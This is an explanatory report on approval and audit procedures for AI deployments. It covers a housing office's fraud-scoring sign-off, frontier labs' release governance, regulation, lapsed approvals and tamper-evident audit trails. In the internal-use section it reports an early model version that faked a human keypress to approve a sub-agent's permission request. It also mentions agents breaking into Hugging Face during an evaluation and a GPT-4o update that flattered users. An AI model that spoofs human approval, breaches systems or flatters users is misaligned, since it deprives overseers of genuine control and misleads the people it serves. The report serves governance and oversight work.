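Unlike a shuttle launch, an AI deployment can be done in stages. An office can run a scoring system for months without acting on its scores, or try it on a few claims, so a signatory who is unsure can ask for more evidence. But Thiokol's engineers had identified the specific hazard, whereas with an AI system there may be no dissent to record because nobody has noticed the problem yet.

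### Conditions, expiry and fresh approval

An AI system may change after approval, unlike a batch of medicine, which has a fixed recipe and specifications that a laboratory can test. The developer may update the system, and its accuracy may change even without an update because the people it scores change. If the system runs on another company's servers, the deployer may not know about an update unless the contract requires notice.

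Boeing also changed MCAS after testing it. In March 2016, its managers approved a redesign that let the software act at lower speeds. Boeing later acknowledged that it had not repeated several tests after the redesign. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, engineers agreed on further adjustments. According to the email recording their meeting, the changes were "minimal" and required no additional flight testing.

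The people making a change should not be the ones who decide whether it is minor. The rule for medicines is a useful model. If something unexpected happens in production, a Qualified Person may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and an investigation finds that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. A fraud score has no registered specifications, so the deployer must set its own criteria. A change is *material*, and needs fresh approval, if it could plausibly affect whether the system still meets those criteria.

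Staff should compare each update with the version that the signatories approved. If they compare it only with the previous update, many small changes can add up to a different system that no one approved.

An expiry date on a sign-off covers gradual changes that nobody reports, because the system eventually shuts down unless someone renews the approval. Renewal can also become routine, and one remedy is to change who signs. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux for term limits or rotation in oversight roles, so that overseers do not grow too close to the organisations they oversee.

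### A tested way to withdraw the system

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". Switching off the housing office's software would stop new checks but would not release payments the office was already withholding, so someone would have to go through those cases. The office would also need caseworkers who still know how to choose which claims to check without the software. If it has lost them, the director cannot realistically refuse to renew the system, however badly it performs. A shutdown drill would help the office find these problems before an emergency.

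### A complete procedure for the housing office

This procedure assumes that the software may request documents on its own, but a caseworker decides in advance whether to withhold a payment or check an unfamiliar kind of claim. The figures are illustrative.

1. **Proposal.** The head of the fraud team names the software version, its data sources, the score that triggers a request and the claims it covers. The team benefits from any savings, so its head may not sign.
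2. **Criteria.** Before any trial, the two signatories publish the pass marks in the table below. If a mark later turns out to be badly chosen, they set a new one and run a new trial.
3. **Trial.** For three months the system scores real claims without affecting them. Caseworkers make practice decisions on its proposals, and staff from outside the fraud team check the results.
4. **Objections.** Caseworkers, tenants' groups and the developer may object in writing. The fraud team may reply, but may not edit or summarise the objections.
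5. **Public approval.** The city council votes on whether the office may use the system. Without a vote in favour, it stays off.
6. **Signatures.** The director and the head of tenant services read the evidence and the objections. Each records a decision with reasons before seeing the other's. Both must approve, and a missing signature counts as a refusal.
7. **Release.** The IT department checks both signatures and opens access to live claims for the approved version only.
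8. **Expiry.** The approval ends after 12 months. Renewal requires new test results and two new signatures.

The head of tenant services reports to the city's chief executive and has no savings target. The city's auditor does not sign, because the auditor must later judge whether the procedure worked.

| Evidence required | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Proposals without good grounds | At most 11 in a random sample of 400 |
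| Treatment of particular groups, such as disabled tenants | At most 20 in a separate sample of 400 for each group |
| Caseworkers' detection rate | At least 30 of 40 seeded errors refused |
| Caseworkers' mistaken refusals | At most 5% of sound proposals |
| Time for each caseworker decision | At least 30 minutes with the planned staff |
| Withdrawal drill | Staff switch the system off, select claims by hand for a week and review all withheld payments within one working day |
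| Legal review | Written advice on data protection law and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights |

The pass mark allows at most 11 faulty proposals in 400, just under 3%. Samples vary, and with 12 the office could no longer be confident that the true rate was below 5%. Because the office refuses approval when the evidence is unclear, a system with a true rate of 2.5% would still fail about 30% of the time. A larger sample would make such failures less common. The mark for each group is looser because every extra test gives a sound system another chance to fail by bad luck. Forty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, but adding more in a short trial would make faults look too common, so the office continues seeding after approval.

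The office needs a fresh approval if:

- the developer retrains or replaces the model;
- the office lowers the trigger score, adds a data source or uses the scores for another purpose;
- caseworkers' time for each decision falls below 30 minutes for a month;
- claims change in a way the trial did not cover, for instance because of new benefit rules or a merger of two banks;
- regular samples or seeded errors show that the system or the caseworkers no longer meet a pass mark;
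- a tenant suffers serious harm, such as losing a home after the office wrongly withheld a payment.

In the first two cases, the approved version stays in use until both signatories accept the change. If the developer no longer supports that version, the system stops. In the other four cases, the office suspends the system immediately. For a small update, such as a security fix, the IT department scores the trial claims again. If every score matches the approved version's, the head of tenant services may record the update as minor.

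Either signatory or the manager on duty can suspend the system alone, but restarting it requires both signatures.

Nobody may overrule a refusal, so one overcautious official could block a useful system. The fraud team can submit a new proposal if it has new evidence. If the official still refuses without good reasons, the council can ask for an explanation in public and have the city's chief executive appoint someone else. The new signatory would have to read the same objections and answer them in writing.

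## Who approves the release of frontier models

In the housing office's procedure, neither signatory gains from the launch. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, separate approval from commercial interest less clearly. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive normally makes the final decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

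### Anthropic: two executives decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report covering its models together. It approves the report in four steps:

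1. Staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and deployment plans can go ahead.
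4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

The board and the Trust are notified of a plan, but the company can proceed without their approval, although they have other powers over it. The decision-makers receive colleagues' criticism, but the policy doesn't require them to answer it in writing.

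The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a risk report if *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models pose similar risks, plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead. The argument needs extra scrutiny because it can be used to justify almost any release as long as competitors are careless. The policy does not specify who judges whether its role is major, and if the two executives do, they also decide whether they need approval from the board and the Trust.

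New models often come out between risk reports. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on a model's abilities and safeguards, with each major release. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company must also publish an analysis of how it changes the risks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, Anthropic explains that the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on this analysis. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who knows the technology well but also has a stake in the company's success.

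The policy once had a firmer criterion for refusal. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to delay its most capable models either if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

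The policy leaves Anthropic to judge whether to pause in other cases. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its commitments. Even so, a promise to use good judgement is easier to ignore than a rule that a company must publicly rewrite before breaking.

### OpenAI: leaders decide and a committee can intervene

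The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the main advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, so the group cannot block a release itself.

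The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, Delaware's attorney general described a broader power to require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore veto a release, but its sign-off is not required. The value of the veto depends on how early the committee sees the evidence and whether its members have time to read it.

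OpenAI's framework sets two main thresholds. The company may not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It must have safeguards in place while developing a "Critical" model, even if it doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model because of its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

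In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. It is unclear who now does the testing that the advisory group relies on. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the company says the team remains. The group can hardly judge a model well unless someone has the time and independence to test it thoroughly.

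### Google DeepMind: a governance body decides

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, its developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company may make the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

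This is formally a sign-off, but the framework does not name an individual who must give it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who decide are independent of those who want the launch.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Staff experts | Staff who test models and safeguards | The model's developers |
| Who advises | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified in detail |
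| Who can refuse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Leadership; the board's safety committee can halt a release | The appropriate governance body |
| Who is normally only informed | Board and Trust | The safety committee, unless it intervenes | Public authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |
| What the company publishes | Redacted risk reports; a system card with each major release | Safety findings with each frontier release | Model cards and reports on critical capabilities |

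All three companies publish their conclusions but don't routinely publish the advice that decision-makers received. If OpenAI's leaders overruled the Safety Advisory Group, for example, outsiders might never know.

### Internal use is also a deployment decision

A developer's own staff usually work with a new model before customers do. They may let it write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and may give it access to systems that no customer could reach. In these cases the developer is also the deployer, and a mistake can do harm before anyone approves a release. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

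A company can make this decision quickly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. This time it was worried enough to keep the model out of its agentic tools, such as Claude Code, for 24 hours. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, the files that make it work. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block, and the model became available internally on 24 February.

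The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one case that its monitoring found, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve that agent's permission request, which would have made the approval look as if a person had given it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the one-day test window encouraged staff to focus on blatant failures. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to appear in long tasks, which are hard to simulate. The small size of the test group also limited the variety of situations it could try. The company still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it with better preparation. A longer review would help, but some faults may appear only in real use. It could therefore be safer to limit the model's access at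 first and expand it gradually than to make one decision after a day of tests.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The most capable model in the company's February risk report was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Under the current policy, Anthropic's risk reports must cover an internal model if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than models already covered, either from misalignment or from automating research. This includes any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes that determination between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next report must also discuss whether decisions to use such models still look reasonable. The policy sets no deadline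 for making the determination, so the 30 days may begin well after staff start using the model.

The August 2026 report covered an unreleased system, "Model 2". thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest released model at the time and intended only for internal use. The only release decision the company makes for such a model is whether to approve internal use, so there is no later pre-launch review to catch problems missed at that stage.

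In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage. Google DeepMind's framework extends safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for automating AI research.

### What California and the EU require

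California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to others, but it also sets requirements for internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

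The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a stronger decision rule. Developers that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable. Each developer chooses its criteria in advance and explains them to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet both California's law and the EU code. The framework accordingly has separate sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on who is responsible for managing it.

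These rules do not require California or the EU to approve a frontier model before release, so the initial decision stays with the company. A regulator can penalise a developer that breaks its obligations, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a recall cannot undo harm the model has already caused or retrieve stolen files.

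### Approvals that were skipped, rushed or overruled

The clearest reported case of a skipped approval involves GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important releases. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning of the tests. Microsoft first replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

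Microsoft could evidently run the model without the safety board's permission. A technical lock, like the one the housing office's IT department controls, would have forced the company to ask first.

OpenAI's directors also struggled to find out what the joint board had approved. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, chief executive Sam Altman told them that the joint board had cleared three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had cleared only one. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had caused it. That conclusion doesn't settle whether the joint board had cleared all three enhancements.

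OpenAI has also faced criticism for rushing tests. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had about a week to safety-test GPT-4o, and that the company sent out launch party invitations before they finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A short test can still be a good one, but testers know that it is harder to refuse a release once the company has invited guests.

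In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The model had scored well, and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give the testers' impressions against these results. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company admitted that the release had been a mistake and said that it would treat such problems as reasons to block future launches.

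In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed some smaller lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the risk to safety to be minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but Anthropic set it itself after missing the earlier deadline.

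Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the first release was experimental. Until the card appeared, outsiders had little evidence that Google had completed its safety work, though the delay does not show that anyone skipped an internal approval.

We know of these cases because former staff spoke to journalists or the companies disclosed them, so we cannot tell from them how often approvals fail. A company with no known cases may have better procedures or may have kept its failures private.

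### The case for letting executives decide

Executives can decide quickly how to release a model. When Anthropic saw how well Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws, it gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence and withheld it from general release. An outside approver might have taken months to reach the same decision, while defenders waited for a useful tool. Executives can also withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with an update that made its model flatter users.

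Company insiders also know things that are hard to pass on. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they no longer revealed its limits, so the company had to rely more on trends and on the impressions of staff who used the model, which it admits are subjective. An outsider who reads only the final report would miss much of this. However, the more a decision depends on impressions, the easier it is for people who want a launch to interpret them favourably.

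Another reason to let the chief executive alone approve a release is responsibility. If a government agency approves it, the company can blame the agency when something goes wrong, which a chief executive who signs alone cannot do. But this works only if someone can hold the executive to account, and no executive or company could compensate the public for a catastrophe.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is some evidence that executives can restrain themselves, since the company states that its scaling policy did not require this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of the company's work. But both companies were responding to dangers that would have embarrassed them quickly. Executives have less reason to hold back when the harm would come later, fall on other people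 or be hard to trace to their model.

### The case for outside approval

People outside the company bear most of the catastrophic risk from a frontier model, but the company receives most of the profit. An outside approver could weigh the risk without needing the launch to succeed, and could apply the same standard to every developer. This would address Anthropic's reason for abandoning its original pledge, since a company waiting for approval would know that its competitors had to wait too.

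Anthropic states in its policy that, in the long run, it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until then, Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary agreements.

So far, outsiders mostly advise on releases. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic says that external testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. The evaluation group METR went further in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). However, Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

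An outside approver could also fail. It would need staff who understand frontier models, and the companies can pay such people far more than a government can. It might then rely on the developers' own tests, as the US aviation regulator relied on Boeing's employees. It could also be too cautious, because the public is more likely to notice when it approves a harmful model than when it delays a useful one. An approver in one country also cannot stop a developer in another from releasing a model.

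As a smaller first step, Anthropic could require its board and the Trust to approve every risk report, as it already does for reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI could require its safety committee to sign off on each release instead of giving it only a veto. Both companies would still need good evidence, but a busy committee could no longer approve a release by staying silent.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

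In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

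The wait would make internal use a regulated decision. If it had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, Anthropic would have had to wait until some time between 25 April and 25 May to use the model to help build a successor. Anthropic's own review took 24 hours. The extra time would have let testers try longer tasks, and the incidents that emerged in early use could have informed the decision. However, a wait achieves little if nobody has to examine the model during it or has the power to extend it.

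Whether a model had to wait would depend on what counts as "much stronger". Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than its predecessor, so it might not have triggered a wait. A developer could also avoid a wait by dividing a large advance into several modest ones. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, as the housing office can with software updates.

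Officials deciding whether to block training would have no finished model to test, so they would have to rely on forecasts, results from earlier models and the developer's planned safeguards. They would sometimes block a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. The argument for accepting these mistakes is that a model can do damage inside the company during or soon after training, before anyone decides whether to release it.

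David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies seek rules that suit them and keep smaller rivals out, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible for assessments and resident evaluators, because a large company can absorb their cost more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the wait, which would mainly slow companies that had just made a large advance. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier and by preventing companies from choosing their own evaluators. If a chief executive would benefit from a rule, that is a reason to examine its details, but it does not show that the public would be safer without the rule.

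## What an audit trail must record and prove

According to Keach Hagey, Helen Toner had to ask for proof of what OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had approved. With a good audit trail, Toner could have looked up each approval without relying on anyone's word.

Nearly all software produces logs, but engineers usually design them to help find faults. A log may show that a program stopped at 10:41 without showing who approved its last action, or why.

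### How an audit trail differs from a debugging log

| Property | Debugging log | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What engineers need to find a fault | What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision, including the evidence and the reasons |
| Attribution | Often a program or a shared account | A particular person or software version, and whoever gave them authority |
| Completeness | Engineers may keep a sample or switch the log off | Every decision of the kinds chosen in advance, with any gaps visible |
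| Integrity | Administrators can edit or delete entries | Nobody can change an entry without leaving evidence |
| Accessibility | Open to the engineering team | Open to auditors, and to affected people in their own case, without help from the staff under examination |

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that an ordinary log typically records a payment with an entry like "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it. An auditor could confirm that the money moved but not that anyone had authorised it.

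Completeness is harder, because an organisation has to decide beforehand which events belong in the trail. Some of the most important events are things that did not happen. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. In the housing office, that would include a payment that stopped without a caseworker's approval.

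An organisation can keep a good audit trail for a system that nobody fully understands. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes *auditability*, whether a system can be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards, from *explainability*, whether people can understand how it works. The housing office may be unable to explain how the software produced a score of 87, but its records can still show whether the caseworker looked at anything else. The paper names poor logging as one of the main obstacles to auditing AI, and reports that developers often regard documentation as optional and too time-consuming.

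### A complete record of one approval

Suppose the housing office's software proposes withholding a tenant's payment and a caseworker agrees. A full record might contain the following invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 412, 14 March 2028, 10:41:07 |
| System | Fraud score, version 3.2.1, with a trigger score of 80 |
| Input | Claim 58213 as it stood at 10:02, with copies of its eight documents |
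| Output | Score of 87 and a proposal to withhold April's payment |
| What the caseworker saw | Copies of the screens; the caseworker opened the February bank statement and the tenancy agreement, but not the other six documents |
| Time spent | File open for 39 minutes, with activity in 33 of them |
| First opinion | "Withhold", entered at 10:29, before the score appeared |
| Decision | Caseworker 17 approved the proposal |
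| Reasons | "February statement shows a second salary of €1,450 that the claimant did not declare" |
| Authority | Section 4 of the office's rules, which lets caseworkers withhold payments; the system's sign-off of 3 January 2028, valid for 12 months |
| Effect | The payment system confirmed the hold at 10:41:09 |
| Link | Fingerprint of record 411 |

The input field needs copies of the documents in the claim file, because the file changes. If the record contained only a link to the file, an auditor who opened it in June would also see documents that arrived in May, after the decision, and could wrongly conclude that the caseworker had ignored them.

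The list of opened documents can matter more than the time spent. If one of the six unopened documents is a letter in which the tenant declared the second job, the record shows that the office had the letter but the caseworker did not open it. The tenant can then contest the decision on the facts, and the director can check whether the screen made the letter hard to find.

A refusal needs an equally full record. Otherwise an auditor could examine why caseworkers stopped payments but not why they let fraudulent claims through.

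### What the law requires

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitoring by the developer after sale and by the deployer during operation.

Article 12 leaves most of what the log must contain open. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technology association, lists the only fixed minimum, which applies to remote biometric identification. That log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not expressly require the log to identify the reviewer. A developer could therefore argue that a log of scores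 and software errors is enough for the housing office, even if it cannot show which caseworker approved what. Article 12 does not mention protection against tampering either.

The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for the housing office. If it deleted the record of 14 March in mid-September, the record would not be available to a tenant who sued in October. The director would also have logs for only about half of the 12 months before the sign-off came up for renewal.

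American rules on medicines are more specific about changes and signatures. In 1997, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11, its regulation on electronic records and signatures. It requires companies to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not obscure the earlier entry, and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself.

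Part 11 also requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. In the housing office, this would separate "I have read this file" from "I authorise this hold", which a button marked "approve" does not. Unless the signature is biometric, it needs two components, such as a user name and a password. Someone who signs many records in one sitting must still enter at least one component each time, which slows mindless approval but does not prevent it.

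In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing several provisions of Part 11, including the one on audit trails, but it still expected companies to meet the underlying record-keeping rules.

### Draft standards and proposals

Standards bodies are working on the details that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging and a model of the information to record. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard was in final draft but not yet finished. According to VDE's summary of an earlier draft, a system should create log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when a person intervenes. That draft set no fixed format, so an auditor might still have trouble comparing logs from two systems that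 follow it.

CEN's draft adapts the international one to the AI Act. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, developers who follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. An authority or the developer should be able to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing whether a caseworker had considered the claim. The draft is stricter than the Act about retention, however. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, organisations would have to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. For a tenant who loses a home, that could take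 much longer than six months.

Other proposals, which deal with AI agents, are Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft has no formal standing and expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposed a format for agents' logs, passed its expiry date in September 2026. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft passed its expiry date that November.

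Sharif's format requires every record to include the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. A field for a human override is optional, and no field records how long a reviewer looked. An organisation could follow the format completely and learn very little about its reviewers. Sharif cites Article 12 for the EU's six-month log retention rule, which is in Articles 19 and 26.

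### From person to agent to sub-agent

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The audit trail must then show whose authority the sub-agent was using. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover what a person asked for, approved or refused.
- **Action records** cover what an agent did, as observed at the point where it took effect.
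- **Delegation records** show who passed authority to whom, for what purpose and until when.
- **Authorisation transition records** show each change in what an agent may do.

All the records from one task share an identifier, and each one points to the event that prompted it. In the housing office, the chain could look like this:

1. A caseworker asks an agent to complete the file for claim 58213. The agent may read the file and request documents until 17:00.
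2. The agent passes part of the task to a sub-agent, which may request one bank statement and must do so before noon.
3. The sub-agent sends the request. Its record lists the caseworker, the agent and the sub-agent in that order.
4. The bank makes its own record of what it received and from whom.

An auditor who starts with the bank's record can follow the pointers back to the caseworker. No participant may remove or reorder the earlier names. The bank's record is particularly useful because it does not depend on either agent's account of itself.

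Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample records illustrate what an auditor might look for. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, with the same task identifier, the user does not give the agent permission to write to the calendar until 10:02. The agent also gives a sub-agent the right to send email, although none of the samples shows that the agent had that right. The samples only illustrate the format, but if they came from a real task, an auditor would want to know why the agent acted two minutes before it had permission.

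An audit trail must record how an agent's permissions change over time. If it listed only current permissions, a calendar change the agent made before it was allowed to write to the calendar would look legitimate.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Anyone who controls a database can usually change an entry without leaving a visible trace. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses a *hash function*, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Sharif uses the hash function SHA-256, and nobody has published a practical way to find a different record that matches a given SHA-256 fingerprint.

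Each record in the chain includes the fingerprint of the record before it. If *H* is the hash function, then:

fingerprint stored in record *n* = *H*(record *n* − 1)

The software writes the record in a standard form before calculating the fingerprint, because even an extra space would change the result. SHA-256 fingerprints have 64 characters, but the invented ones below have four so that they are easier to follow.

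| Record | Content | Fingerprint of the previous record | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim A: file open 31 minutes, approved | None | 4d7a |
| 2 | Claim B: file open 4 seconds, approved | 4d7a | 91c3 |
| 3 | Claim C: file open 28 minutes, refused | 91c3 | e60f |

Suppose the tenant in claim B complains, and a manager wants to hide that the caseworker had the file open for only four seconds.

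1. The manager changes "4 seconds" to "40 minutes" in record 2.
2. The fingerprint of record 2 is now 2b58, but record 3 still contains the old one, 91c3.
3. An auditor recalculates the fingerprint of record 2, compares it with the one in record 3 and sees that they differ.
4. To prevent this, the manager also replaces 91c3 with 2b58 in record 3. All three records now agree with each other.
5. Changing record 3 has altered its own fingerprint from e60f to 7a14. If the auditor already has a copy of e60f, the forgery is still detectable.

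Without that copy, the manager would succeed. In a longer chain, the manager would have to recalculate every later record, but a computer can do that in moments. Record 3 is even easier to falsify because it is the last in the chain. No later record contains its fingerprint, so the manager could change or delete it without altering anything else.

Someone outside the manager's control must therefore hold the latest fingerprint. The housing office could send it to the city's auditor and a tenants' association every evening. Neither would learn anything about the claims from it, but one of them might notice if the office later changed that day's records. Records can still be altered before the evening's fingerprint is sent, so an office with more at stake might send one every few minutes. Using two recipients also makes it harder for the office to give different people different versions of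 the same history.

Digital signatures can add protection, because a forger would also need the signing key. But the outside copy is still needed if the person who wants to alter the records controls that key. A system should not be able to change the log that covers it, since it could then remove evidence of its own mistakes.

### Finding one record among a million

A tenant may want to check that the office has not replaced the record of their claim. With a simple hash chain, they would need every later record up to the latest fingerprint, including those about other tenants. A *Merkle tree* lets them check without needing those records.

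The office first calculates a fingerprint for each record. It joins these fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, then repeats this until only one is left. This last fingerprint, the *root*, depends on every record in the tree. Eight records take three rounds, since eight fingerprints become four, then two, then one. A tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records takes 20 rounds.

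To prove that a record is in the tree, the office gives the tenant one fingerprint for each of the 20 rounds. The tenant calculates the fingerprint of their own record, combines it with the first one from the office, calculates the fingerprint of the pair, and repeats the process with the next. If the final result matches the root that the city's auditor holds, the record is in the tree and nobody has altered it since the office sent the auditor the root.

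The 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, and do not disclose the other records. Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint. The office would need 14 for a year's 12,000 approvals.

Public logs of website security certificates have used Merkle trees since 2013. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a similar service for agents, in which an independent log issues a receipt for each record it accepts, showing that the record existed at that point. Separate evidence, called *attestation*, can show which software produced the record and how it was configured. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with more than one service if an organisation needs protection against a compromised service.

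### What an intact log cannot prove

An intact chain with an outside copy shows that nobody has changed the records since the recipient received that copy, but not that the office recorded every event. If a caseworker phones a colleague in the payments team and asks for a payment to stop, the approval screen never opens and no record is created.

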